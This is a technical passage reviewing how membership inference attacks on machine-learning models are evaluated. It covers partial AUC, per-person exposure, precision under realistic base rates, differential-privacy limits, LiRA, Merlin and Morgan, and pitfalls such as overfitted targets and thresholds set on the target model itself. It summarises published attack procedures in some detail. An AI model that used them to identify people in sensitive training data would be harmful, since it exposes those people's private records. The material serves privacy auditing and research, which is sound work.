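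*Res-MIA* (2026), which attacks models that several parties have trained together, departs from the consensus by relying mainly on AUC, on the grounds that the threshold may vary between deployments. That is a good reason to publish the whole ROC curve, but a weaker reason to average over it. More than half of a typical AUC comes from false-positive rates above 50%, which no attacker who wanted to be believed would accept.

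A better defence of accuracy is that different users of an attack can tolerate different mistakes. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, recommend balanced accuracy when a false alarm and a missed member are about equally bad. For a copyright owner looking for every work that a developer may have used, a missed member is worse than a false alarm, which can be checked later. For this user, they suggest measuring how many non-members the attack can rule out while missing at most 0.1% of members.

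Their own tests show how much the choice matters. On a CIFAR-100 model, the quantile-regression attack had a balanced accuracy of 80.5% and RMIA had 75.3%. At a 0.1% false-positive rate RMIA found 9.4% of the members and quantile regression found 0.24%. When allowed to miss 0.1% of members, both attacks could rule out just under half of the non-members. Someone choosing between the two would pick a different attack depending on which column they read. (LiRA did poorly here, with 2.5% of members found, but Chen and colleagues trained only five shadow models, too few for it to work well.)

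### Partial AUC

A single point on the ROC curve can mislead too, because an attack may do well at a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1% and badly at rates on either side. A recent compromise is the partial AUC, the area under only the left end of the curve. Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) use it in *LeakBoost* for false-positive rates up to 1%, arguing that it is more stable than a single point. Their test has 10,000 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means ten of them are wrongly identified as members. At lower rates, one more mistake can change the result dramatically.

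Partial AUC values are small when they cover only false-positive rates from 0 to 0.01. A perfect attack scores 0.01, and random guessing scores 0.00005. Dividing the partial AUC by 0.01 gives the average true-positive rate over that range, which is easier to interpret.

Taub and colleagues tested an existing white-box attack, GLiR, on its own and with an extra step that they call LeakBoost. The extra step builds an artificial image that produces nearly the same activations in the target model as the candidate image, and GLiR then scores the artificial image instead. These are the results for an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100:

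| | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Partial AUC up to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiR alone | 0.675 | 1.56% | 0.18% | 0.000085 |
| GLiR with LeakBoost | 0.653 | 30.49% | 3.38% | 0.001701 |

The full AUC falls slightly while the number of members found rises almost twentyfold. The partial AUC also rises twentyfold, with the average true-positive rate going from under 1% to 17%. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* also reports a partial AUC, which it calls "truncated AUC". In that study, quantile regression was clearly the best attack at low false-positive rates, but no attack consistently had the highest full AUC, and RMIA had the highest on CIFAR-10.

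Partial AUC still depends on the choice of cut-off. The ROC curve rises from left to right, so most of the area up to a 1% false positive rate comes from rates between 0.5% and 1%. A tester who cares about a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would need a much lower cut-off and many more non-members.

### Averaging over people

All these measures, including the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, count successes across a whole set of records, so they can miss a complete loss of privacy for one person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows this with a deliberately absurd "name and shame" training method, which outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 otherwise. The output reveals whether that person's record was used and nothing about anyone else. On a test set of 50,000 records,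 the best possible attack has a true-positive rate at most 0.002 percentage points above its false-positive rate. The method would pass the usual tests, and adding more people to the data would make it look even safer.

The same problem occurs in real models, though it is milder. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from Aerni and colleagues in which an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% found 4% of members on average but identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. Aerni and colleagues therefore recommend testing attacks on the most vulnerable records, or on artificial records planted to resemble them.

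Jälkö and colleagues add that an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% across the whole test can have a higher or lower rate for a particular person. In the earlier LiRA example, an attacker who flags anyone with a likelihood ratio above 10 will falsely accuse patient A about 1.2% of the time when the model was trained without A's record. For patient B, whose record hardly affects the model, the chance is less than one in a million. In their experiments, applying a single threshold to everyone's LiRA scores overstated how exposed people were on average. They correct this by measuring how many standard deviations each output lies from the average for models trained without the record, so that one threshold gives everyone the same false-positive rate.

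Measuring a rate of 0.1% directly for one person takes thousands of models trained without that person's record. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, instead calculate an AUC for each patient from the centres and spreads of the two curves that LiRA fits:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below the given value. Patient A's AUC is 0.98 and patient B's is 0.64. Each AUC covers one person and averages over the models that training might have produced, so other people who are well protected cannot dilute it. But Jälkö and colleagues caution that it may miss rare leaks. If one training run in a thousand exposed a patient completely and the others revealed nothing, that patient's AUC would be about 0.5.

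## Calculating precision when few candidates are members

Precision, the share of flagged people who really are members, depends on both of an attack's rates and on the base rate.

### The formula

Suppose an attacker tests *N* candidates and a share *p* of them are members. The attack flags the share TPR of the *pN* members and the share FPR of the (1 − *p*)*N* non-members. Dividing the number of flagged members by the total number of flagged people cancels *N*, which leaves

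precision = *p* · TPR / (*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR)

For the invented test on 1,000 candidates, the formula gives (10% × 42%) / (10% × 42% + 90% × 2%) = 70%, the same precision as counting gives.

*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2024) illustrates the effect of the base rate with an attack on 2,000 people. The attack flags every member and wrongly flags 5% of non-members. If half of the people are members, it flags all 1,000 of them and 50 non-members, so its precision is 95%. If only 1% are members, the same attack, with the same error rates, flags 20 members and 99 non-members, so its precision is 17%.

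With a much lower false-positive rate, precision still falls as members become rarer, but it stays high for longer. LiRA identified 8.4% of the members of a CIFAR-10 model's training set at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows the results of an attack with those rates on 1,000 members mixed with increasing numbers of non-members.

| Base rate | Non-members in the pool | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
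|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 84 | 1 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 84 | 9 | 90.3% |
| 1% | 99,000 | 84 | 99 | 45.9% |
| 0.1% | 999,000 | 84 | 999 | 7.8% |

The calculation is easier in odds. The odds that a flagged person is a member are the odds before the attack multiplied by TPR / FPR:

*p* / (1 − *p*) × TPR / FPR

Here TPR / FPR is 84. At a base rate of 1%, the odds of membership start at 1 to 99 and rise to 84 to 99, a precision of 45.9%. When members are rare, a tenfold drop in the base rate lowers precision about as much as a tenfold drop in TPR / FPR, which is the ROC curve's height above the diagonal on a logarithmic graph. A single person's likelihood ratio multiplies the odds in the same way. Patient A, whose record had a ratio of 27 in the LiRA example, has a 75% probability of being a member if the base rate is 10%, and a 21% probability if it is 1%.

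A tester can also start from a target precision and calculate how far the true-positive rate must exceed the false-positive rate. For a precision of 95%, an attack must flag 19 members for every non-member it flags. Its true-positive rate must therefore be its false-positive rate multiplied by 19 and by the number of non-members per member. That means 19 times the false-positive rate at a base rate of 50%, 171 times at 10% and 1,881 times at 1%. An attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% cannot reach 95% precision at a base rate of 1%, because its precision would be 91% even if it found every member.

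Jebreel and colleagues call an attack reliable only if it reaches 95% precision when 10% of candidates are members. They chose 95% so that a flagged person could not plausibly deny being in the data. When they recalculated published results at that base rate, 16 of 61 combinations of attack and data set passed, although some of the others lacked the figures needed to judge them. On CIFAR-100, the shadow-model classifier of Shokri and colleagues had 97% precision with equal numbers of members and non-members, but only 78% when one candidate in ten was a member. The precision of another attack on CIFAR-100 fell from 98.65% to 89.02%. The 95% threshold is sensible for proof, but as Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge, a less precise list can still help an investigator decide where to look.

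### Choosing the base rate

The base rate depends on which people an attacker would test, so two attackers using the same attack on the same model can face different base rates. Suppose a hospital has treated 50,000 people in a city of one million and trains a classifier on the records of 5,000 of them. An insurer testing everyone on a list of the hospital's patients has a base rate of 10%, while an attacker testing all the city's residents has a base rate of 0.5%. With LiRA's rates from the table above, the insurer's precision would be 90% and the other attacker's 30%.

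The false-positive rate may also depend on the candidate pool, because the hospital's other patients resemble the members more closely than a random resident does. The attacker also needs each candidate's record in the form the model accepts. Most residents of the city have no admission on record to test, so a base rate calculated for the whole city applies to an attacker who guesses or invents the missing details.

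Francis and Wagner calculated base rates for the Texas hospital records that Shokri and colleagues used. The dataset had about 67,000 records from several hospitals, of which 10,000 were used as training data. Nobody had selected the patients by disease, so a successful attack would show only that a person had been in hospital.

If the attacker knows which hospitals contributed records and that the person would have gone to one of them, the pool is the population those hospitals serve. Francis and Wagner estimate that a fifth of these people were admitted during the four years in question and that about a sixth of the records ended up in the training set, which gives one member for about every 30 non-members. If the attacker knows only that the records come from Texas, the pool is the whole state. Francis and Wagner put its population at 2.4 million and get one member for every 240 non-members.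 But Texas had about 25 million people at the 2010 census, so a ratio of one to 2,500 is more realistic.

The next table applies the formula to LiRA's results on these records, using rates that Francis and Wagner read from a graph by Carlini and colleagues.

| False-positive rate | Members found | Precision, 30 non-members per member | Precision, 240 per member | Precision, 2,500 per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
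| 0.001% | 10% | 99.7% | 97.7% | 80.0% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 98.5% | 89.3% | 44.4% |
| 0.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 59.3% | 12.3% |
| 1% | 50% | 62.5% | 17.2% | 2.0% |

By Francis and Wagner's own figures, LiRA finds a fifth of the members at a precision above 98% when there are 30 non-members per member. This contradicts their conclusion that the risk is extremely low and their statement that LiRA reaches 95% precision for only one target in 8,000. Their conclusion does fit the older attack of Shokri and colleagues, which found 0.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, for a precision of 40% with the same ratio of non-members to members.

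A tester rarely knows who will attack a model or what the attacker will know, and the Texas example shows that even a careful estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten. Francis and Wagner therefore suggest that every paper report precision and recall for the same set of ratios, such as one member to 2, 5, 10 and 50 non-members, so that readers can find the case closest to their own and compare attacks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* also recommends trying several plausible base rates when the true one is unknown. A set that stops at 50 would leave out two of the three Texas columns, so an auditor of a model trained on a small part of a large population should include ratios with more than 50 non-members per member.

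Base rates have affected policy in genetics. After Homer and colleagues' 2008 study of pooled DNA, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) restricted access to summary statistics from genetic studies. From 2009 on, other researchers objected that the papers on membership inference attacks on such data ignored the base rate. A 2016 NIH workshop concluded that the risk was small and did not justify the restrictions, which have since ended.

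### Why precision needs recall beside it

An attacker can usually raise precision by flagging fewer people, so a high precision may cover only a few people. Jebreel and colleagues found several attacks with a reported precision of 100% that identified hardly any members. One attack identified a single member in a set of handwritten digits. Another identified one patient in a set of hepatitis records and an average of about three images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

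Researchers disagree about how much a precise attack with tiny coverage matters. Francis and Wagner argue that it poses little risk, especially if the people it exposes are a random few, because an attacker who has a particular target will almost always learn nothing. They would worry more about an attack that worked on a recognisable group, such as people with high incomes. Carlini and colleagues argue that reliably identifying a few people in a sensitive medical data set is a privacy violation, however many others the attack misses.

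The first argument concerns how likely someone is to attempt the attack, and the second concerns what happens to the people it identifies. Readers can weigh both only if the tester reports recall as well as precision, preferably giving recall as a number of people. Even a recall of 0.1% means that the attack identifies 1,000 patients in a training set of one million.

### When a handful of errors decides the result

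The precision formula is reliable only if the measured false-positive rate is, and very low rates are based on very few errors. *ImpMIA* (2025), which tests an attack on pools of different sizes, notes that a rate of 0.01% allows two false positives among 25,000 non-members and five among 55,000. The attack found more members at that rate in the larger pool, even though the extra non-members created more chances for false positives. When no false positives were allowed, the results stayed about the same.

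A false positive rate estimated from only a few false positives is uncertain. If a test produces two false positives among 25,000 non-members, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.001% to 0.029%, a thirtyfold range. With 25 false positives, it runs from 0.065% to 0.148%. If an attack finds 8.4% of members and its false positive rate is within this second interval, its precision is between 98.3% and 99.2% when half of the candidates are members, so the uncertainty hardly matters. When only 1% of candidates are members, its precision could be anywhere between 36% and 57%.

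Calculated precision is most misleading when a test finds no false positives. Suppose an attack flags 50 of 25,000 members and none of 25,000 non-members. The formula gives a precision of 100% at every base rate, because the measured false-positive rate is zero. But that result is also compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.012% (3 in 25,000). At that rate, precision would be 65% with a base rate of 10%, and 14% with a base rate of 1%. Jebreel and colleagues count attacks with no false positives as reliable whatever the base rate. This would follow if the true rate were zero, which a finite test cannot show.

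Low false-positive rates also make recall unstable. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, each CIFAR-10 model had about 30,000 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.001% allowed no false positives. The threshold then had to be higher than the highest non-member score, and one unusual photograph could change the number of members found. Across target models, recall averaged 3.96% with a standard deviation of 1.06 points, about a quarter of the average. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, recall averaged 10.27% with a standard deviation of 0.56 points, about a twentieth of the average. These figures come from thresholds set on the target model's own scores, and an attacker who has to set them elsewhere may get a different false-positive rate.

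The remedy is to test more non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, a test needs 2.5 million non-members to produce about 25 false positives, which is feasible with photographs but seldom with patients. Testing the same people against many target models produces more errors to count, but the errors may not be independent, because a person who is easily mistaken for a member of one model's training data may be easily mistaken for a member of another's. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), a survey, recommends reporting results at low false-positive rates only when the test is large enough to estimate them reliably, and always stating the mix of members and non-members.

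### Publishing the two rates or the precision

Carlini and colleagues prefer to report the true-positive and false-positive rates because the base rate is often unknown. A tester who publishes a precision has to assume a base rate, and if the paper does not state it, the figure is useless to anyone whose pool has a different one. With the two rates, readers can calculate precision using the base rate of their own pool.

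Francis and Wagner object that leaving readers to calculate precision themselves makes the risk hard to judge, especially for non-experts. They do praise Carlini and colleagues' logarithmic graphs, which let them calculate the precision for Texas.

The formula makes the two ways of reporting interchangeable as long as the base rate is known, as Carlini and colleagues themselves point out. Solving it for the false-positive rate gives

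FPR = TPR × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision

The CIFAR-100 attack by Shokri and colleagues had 97% precision and 99% recall with equal numbers of members and non-members, which implies a false-positive rate of about 3.1%. A tester can satisfy both sides with almost no extra work by publishing the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, along with precision and recall at several stated base rates.

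An attacker who knows the false-positive rate but not the base rate can still estimate precision from the number of people flagged. In a pool of 100,000, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces at most about 100 false positives on average. If the attack flags 183 people, roughly 83 or more are probably members, so precision is about 45% or more. If it flags 105, precision could be as low as about 5%. This estimate works only if the false-positive rate is accurate for that pool.

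The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged candidates that are not members, or one minus the average precision. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) aims to keep this rate below a chosen limit. The method calculates a probability for each candidate by comparing its score with the scores of known non-members. For a non-member, the chance that this probability is α or less is at most α. This guarantee limits false positives, and what it implies about precision depends on how many candidates the method flags.

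### Choosing thresholds for precision: Merlin and Morgan

The attacks so far set a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate. Jayaraman and colleagues asked how precise an attack could become if the attacker chose the threshold for precision instead. Their procedure works with any attack that gives each record a score:

1. The attacker draws a training set from the same population as the target's and trains a model on it in the same way.
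2. The attacker scores known members and non-members of this model, mixed in the proportion expected among the real candidates.
3. For each of many limits on the false-positive rate, the attacker finds the threshold that flags the most members without exceeding the limit.
4. The attacker applies the threshold with the highest precision to the target model.

Most of their tests used Purchase-100X, a set of about 300,000 shoppers' records showing which of 600 popular products each person had bought. The target model sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. It was heavily overfitted, with 100% accuracy on its 10,000 training records and 71% on new ones.

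Even with the best threshold, the loss attack reached a precision of only 73% on equal numbers of members and non-members. About 960 of the 10,000 non-members had a loss of exactly zero, so no threshold could flag any members without also flagging nearly 10% of non-members.

Jayaraman and colleagues designed an attack called Merlin, which adds a little random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the loss rises. Training tends to leave the loss near a low point at members' records, so small changes to them should raise it. For a non-member, the loss should be about as likely to fall as to rise. On average, the loss rose 57% of the time for members and 52% for non-members, a small difference. But among records whose loss rose at least 88% of the time, 93% were members.

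Their second attack, Morgan, adds two limits on the loss. It flags a shopper only if the loss rises in at least 88% of the trials and lies between about 0.00003 and 0.0006. The upper limit excludes records that the model fits poorly, and the lower limit excludes the easy records with almost no loss, which ruin the loss attack. An attacker needs only about 100 queries per candidate and no access to the model's weights, but has to train a similar model to find the three thresholds.

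The table gives each attack's highest precision on Purchase-100X, averaged over five target models, with the thresholds chosen afresh for each mix of candidates.

| Attack | Equal numbers | 2 non-members per member | 10 non-members per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 73.0% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| Merlin | 93.4% | 84.0% | 69.7% |
| Morgan | 98.0% | 99.1% | 97.5% |

The formula predicts the fall in the loss attack's precision almost exactly. A precision of 73.0% with equal numbers of members and non-members means the true-positive rate is 2.7 times the false-positive rate. From that ratio, the formula gives a precision of 57.5% with two non-members per member and 21.3% with ten. The attack's membership advantage hardly changed with the proportion of members. On another data set, of news articles, the loss attack had an advantage of about 25 points but a precision of only 58%, even with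 equal numbers.

Morgan's results are impressive but are based on very few people. Its advantage was 0.1 percentage points, which means it found about 10 of the 10,000 members. Its reported precision was 98.0% (± 4.0 points between runs) with equal numbers of members and non-members, and 97.5% (± 5.0) with ten non-members per member. Five runs would produce these figures if four had no false positives and the fifth had one, among 10 people flagged in the first case and 8 in the second.

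Applying the formula to the 98.0% precision measured with equal numbers of members and non-members gives 83% at ten non-members per member, well below the measured 97.5%. The difference may be due to the newly chosen thresholds or to luck, since a single extra mistake would have changed either measured figure noticeably. On the news articles, Morgan's precision was 100% with equal numbers and 93.0% ± 9.8 at ten to one. The results show that an attack can confidently identify a few members when the loss attack cannot. Whether Morgan would remain precise with hundreds of non-members per member is unknown, because Jayaraman and colleagues did not have enough records to test more than ten.

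### The limit that differential privacy sets

All these measurements apply to particular attacks, and a better attack might be more precise. Differential privacy is a guarantee that holds against every attack. It applies to training algorithms that involve randomness, so that the same data can produce different models. In the form that Jayaraman and colleagues use, a training algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets *S* and *S*′ that differ by one record and any set *O* of possible outputs,

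Pr[*M*(*S*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*S*′) ∈ *O*] + δ

Adding or removing one person's record can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1, 148 at ε = 5 and 22,000 at ε = 10. Jayaraman and colleagues set δ to 0.00001, following the usual advice to keep it below one divided by the number of training records. To meet the definition, developers usually limit how much each record can change the weights at each training step, then add random noise to the update.

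The definition limits membership inference directly. For a given candidate, let *O* be all the models that would make the attacker say "member". The true-positive rate is the probability that training produces one of these models with the candidate's record in the data, and the false-positive rate is the same probability without it. So

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Applying the definition to the models that would make the attacker say "non-member" gives another limit:

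TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)

Let *T* be the lower of the two, or 1 if that is smaller still. Jayaraman and colleagues put *T* into the precision formula. With γ non-members per member, that is γ = (1 − *p*) / *p*, their theorem says that

precision ≤ *T* / (*T* + γ · FPR)

When ε = 1 and the false-positive rate is 1%, the first limit on the true-positive rate is 2.7% and the second is 64%, so no attack can find more than 2.7% of members. If half of the candidates are members, the precision is at most 2.7 / (2.7 + 1), or 73%. At a base rate of 10% it is at most 23%, and at 1% it is less than 3%. When δ is negligible, a positive guess can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε, whatever the attacker's threshold.

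With ε = 5 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the first limit is above 100% and the second is 99.3%. An attack could thus have an advantage of up to 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. But with 100 non-members per member, its precision could be at most about 50%, because it would flag about one non-member for every member it flagged. Jayaraman and colleagues use this case to argue that advantage can grossly overstate the threat. The limit on precision depends on the attack's threshold, though, and with the same ε it rises to about 60% at a false-positive rate of 0.67% or lower.

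The allowance δ matters most at the lowest false-positive rates. Even at a false-positive rate of zero, the definition permits a true-positive rate of δ, so an attack could in principle identify one member in 100,000 with certainty. The definition also protects individual records rather than people. If a patient's five hospital stays are five separate records, training with ε = 1 gives that patient roughly the protection that someone with one record would get from ε = 5. The guarantee limits only what an attacker learns from the presence of a record, so an attacker can still use general patterns in the population to guess people's traits.

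Useful models often need an ε too large for the guarantee to limit precision much. At ε = 10 and 100 non-members per member, the theorem allows a precision of 99.5%. Jayaraman and colleagues judged that even ε = 10 added too much noise for their models to be useful. When they attacked these private models with equal numbers of members and non-members, the Morgan attack's highest precision on Purchase-100X was about 71% at ε = 1, close to the theoretical limit of 73% but varying by 17 points between runs. At ε = 10 it was 95%. With ten non-members per member, however, none of their attacks on the private models exceeded a precision of about 17%, compared with a base rate of 9%.

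## Checking whether measured precision holds outside the test

The precision formula applies the true-positive and false-positive rates from a test to a new pool of candidates, so its result is wrong if the attack's rates would be different there. Four common features of a test make an attack look better than it would be in use, and readers can look for signs of each.

- The target model overfits more than a model that a careful developer would release. Its average loss on new records is then many times its average loss on training records.
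- The tester sets the decision threshold with the help of the target model's scores for known members and non-members. The false-positive rate then comes out exactly as intended, or at zero.
- The tester runs the attack only once. A second run, with different random choices, flags different people.
- The non-members differ from the members in something besides membership, such as the year of the record. A classifier that never queries the target model can then tell the two groups apart.

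Jebreel, Khalil and two colleagues studied overfitting, thresholds and repetition together in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. Three of the four also wrote the *Critical Review*, which asks when an attack is a real privacy threat. They used the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, about 52,000 photographs of German traffic signs, and Purchase-100, which contains 197,324 shopping records. For each kind of target model, they trained 256 models, each on a random half of the data. Each model served once as the target, with the other 255 as the attacker's shadow models. This gave 256 results for each kind of model, enough to see how much LiRA's success varies between targets.

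### Overfitted target models

The team trained its baseline models with Carlini and colleagues' recipe. Its regularised models add standard methods against overfitting: more kinds of altered copies of each picture, a stronger penalty on large weights, and dropout, which switches off some of the network's units at random during training. For the photographs, the team also combined these methods with transfer learning, which here meant adapting a model already trained on ImageNet, a large general image collection.

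The loss ratio in the table is the average loss on new records divided by the average loss on training records. The last column shows results for online LiRA with thresholds set on the target itself, so the differences come from the training alone.

| Target model | Accuracy on new records | Loss ratio | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
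| CIFAR-10, regularised | 94.1% | 1.88 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised with transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.36 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 69.3% | 10.16 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 68.2% | 1.50 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised with transfer learning | 83.6% | 1.84 | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs, baseline | 98.7% | 1.37 | 0.27% |
| Traffic signs, regularised with transfer learning | 98.9% | 1.01 | 0.11% |
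| Purchase-100, baseline | 94.9% | 1.70 | 4.5% |
| Purchase-100, regularised | 93.2% | 1.22 | 0.8% |

On CIFAR-10, LiRA found a twentieth as many members in the best model as in the baseline, and the best model was also the most accurate. On CIFAR-100 and Purchase-100, regularisation alone lowered accuracy, but only by one to two points.

The CIFAR-10 baseline classified 99.9% of its training photographs correctly and 93.6% of new ones. This gap of about six points would not have warned anyone, because it is within the ten-point limit that the *Critical Review* uses to call a model not overfitted. But the model's loss was 71 times as high on new photographs as on training ones, because it was almost certain about the ones it had trained on. Across 41 combinations of data, architecture and training method, LiRA's success rose with the ratio between these two losses. The team proposes this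 ratio as a warning sign that a developer can calculate without running any attack.

The ratio is more useful as a warning than as a measurement. The Purchase-100 baseline has a lower ratio than the regularised CIFAR-10 model, yet LiRA finds more of the baseline's members. On CIFAR-100, transfer learning raised the ratio slightly while the number of members found fell. A ratio near 1 can also mean that a model has learned very little. One CIFAR-10 model, trained with an extreme penalty on large weights, had a ratio of 1.00 and an accuracy of 18.9%. Outsiders usually cannot calculate the ratio because they lack the training records, so the developer has to publish it.

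Stopping the training early has a similar effect but lowers accuracy more. Rahmani and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 model at six points during its training. At the end, the model classified all of its training images and 76.8% of new ones correctly, and LiRA found 18.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At an earlier point, when the model classified 86% of its training images and 68.3% of new ones correctly, LiRA found 0.16% of members, barely more than the 0.1% that random guessing would find. Training on randomly cropped copies of the images weakened the attack almost as much, cutting the share of members found from 19.6% to 0.7%, and raised accuracy on new images from 76.6% to 84.3%.

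The team argues from results like these that the models most exposed to LiRA are the least fit for sensitive uses, which require high accuracy on new cases. This is a fair objection to published attack results on badly overfitted models, but it is less reassuring about any particular hospital. The team acknowledges that scarce data or unbalanced classes can bring the loss gap back, and a hospital with forty patients who have a rare disease has both problems. An auditor should attack the model that the hospital will use, or copies trained in exactly the same way.

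### Thresholds set on the target model

Like most testers, Carlini and colleagues chose LiRA's thresholds using the target model's scores for known non-members. The team objects that anyone who already has membership labels for the target's data does not need an attack.

They therefore gave the attacker only the shadow models. The attacker finds the threshold that produces the intended false-positive rate on each of the 255 models, then applies the median of these thresholds to the target. An outsider may also be able to set thresholds on the target itself, using records that are certain to be non-members, for example because they date from after the model's release. Bertran and colleagues' quantile attack does this, but it requires that those records otherwise resemble the candidates.

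The source of the threshold matters most at very low false-positive rates. At an intended rate of 0.001%, which allowed no false positives in this test, thresholds set on the target gave 100% precision for every model at every base rate. The results below are for online LiRA on CIFAR-10 with thresholds from the shadow models, and the ± figures are standard deviations across the 256 targets.

| Target model | Intended false-positive rate | Members found | Precision at a 10% base rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
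|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.001% | 3.99% | 99.5% ± 0.7 | 94.7% ± 6.1 |
| Regularised | 0.001% | 0.22% | 90.9% ± 12.2 | 66.5% ± 34.9 |
| Regularised with transfer learning | 0.001% | 0.08% | 70.8% ± 30.4 | 49.1% ± 44.9 |
| Baseline | 0.1% | 10.2% | 91.9% ± 1.6 | 51.2% ± 5.3 |
| Regularised | 0.1% | 2.8% | 72.8% ± 11.4 | 21.6% ± 7.2 |
| Regularised with transfer learning | 0.1% | 0.56% | 37.3% ± 6.2 | 5.2% ± 1.3 |

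The change of threshold hardly matters for the overfitted baseline. Against the regularised model, the attack's average precision at the strictest setting falls from 100% to 91% when one candidate in ten is a member, and to 67% when one in a hundred is. Regularisation brings the two curves that LiRA fits for each record closer together, so members are harder to tell from non-members and the right threshold depends on chance features of the particular model. A looser threshold carries over more reliably from the shadow models to the target, but it also labels more non-members as members.

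The attack's false-positive rate on a single target can be far higher than its average. Against the regularised models, the rate averaged 0.033% instead of the intended 0.001%, with a standard deviation of 0.466 percentage points. One target with a rate of about 7.5% and 255 targets with rates near 0.004% would produce both figures. On that one target, the attacker would wrongly identify about one in 13 non-members as members.

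Averaging 256 precision values counts such a failure as one poor result among many. Someone on the attacker's list would care more about the share of all accusations that are correct. Calculated from the average true-positive and false-positive rates, that share is 43% at a 10% base rate, less than half the published 91%, and 6% at a 1% base rate.

LiRA performed better than the table shows when it shared standard deviations across records, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for attackers with few shadow models. This variant found 0.64% of the regularised models' members with a false-positive rate of about 0.002%. Its precision averaged 97% at a 10% base rate and 80% at 1%. In this test it outperformed the version in the table even with 255 shadow models, so a test of a well-regularised model should include it.

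Against the traffic-sign model with transfer learning, the standard version of LiRA did no better than chance, flagging 0.038% of members and 0.037% of non-members. Readers could not see this from a report that gives only the intended false-positive rate. A tester should publish the attack's actual false-positive rate on the target and say where the threshold came from.

### Results that change when training is repeated

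Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the records. Two models trained the same way on the same data therefore differ, and an attack flags a different set of people for each.

To see by how much, the team repeated the whole experiment on regularised CIFAR-10 models 12 times, changing only the random choices. They counted a photograph as flagged in a run if LiRA correctly identified it as a member of at least one of that run's 256 models. The overlap between runs is the number of photographs flagged in all of them divided by the number flagged in any of them. (This measure is known as the Jaccard index.)

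They compared these flagged sets with sets chosen by ranking. They ranked each photograph by LiRA's typical score against models trained with it minus the typical score against models trained without it, and selected the highest-ranked photographs. In the table, each ranked set has almost the same number of photographs common to all 12 runs as the flagged set above it.

| Selection rule | Overlap between two runs | Selected in all 12 runs | Selected in at least one run | Overlap across 12 runs |
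|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, intended false-positive rate 0.001% | 50% | 367 | 4,833 | 7.6% |
| Top 2.24% of the ranking | 58% | 368 | 2,280 | 16.1% |
| Flagged, intended false-positive rate 0.1% | 52% | 2,748 | 18,132 | 15.2% |
| Top 10.38% of the ranking | 72% | 2,749 | 8,101 | 33.9% |

Two runs share about half of their flagged photographs, and each further run adds new ones. When the team combined runs of four different training set-ups, the overlap fell to 2.5%. The full rankings were more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. Of the photographs that dropped out of the top 1% from one run to another, about 70% were still in the top 3%. The very top of the ranking is less stable, and only 6 of the 50 highest-ranked photographs were the same in all 12 runs.

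A developer protecting the most exposed records should therefore rank them and treat a generous share from the top of the list as exposed, rather than only those that pass a strict threshold once. But these results do not show that anyone the attack flagged is safe. A hospital releases one model, and that model may reveal a patient's record even if a retrained one would not. The team makes this point too.

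In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) isolated the attacker's randomness by keeping the target model fixed and preparing each of seven attacks six times, with the same data but different random choices. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the overlap between the members found by two preparations of the same attack averaged less than 0.4. Most of the variation came from the random splitting and shuffling of the attacker's data. Starting the shadow models from different weights changed the overlap by no more than 0.05, and adding shadow models raised it only slightly.

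At stricter false-positive rates, almost none of the target's 15,000 members were found by every preparation of an attack. For most attacks, the number was below 50 at a rate of 1% and below 10 at 0.1%.

Only the loss attack of Yeom and colleagues gave identical results every time, because it involves no random choices. But it finds practically no members at low false-positive rates, so repeatability alone is not evidence that an attack works.

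Different attacks also find different people. Wang and colleagues pooled the members that each attack found in any of its six preparations and measured how much these pools overlapped between attacks. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the overlap was generally below 0.4, and generally below 0.1 for members found in all six preparations. LiRA overlapped most with the attack of Ye and colleagues, which uses similar shadow models.

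A single run of a single attack can understate the risk. Wang and colleagues prepared each of four attacks six times and combined them, flagging a record if most preparations of at least one attack flagged it. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the combination found 5.6% of members, compared with 1.0% for the best single attack. With three attacks, including LiRA, more than 95% of the records flagged by all the preparations were members.

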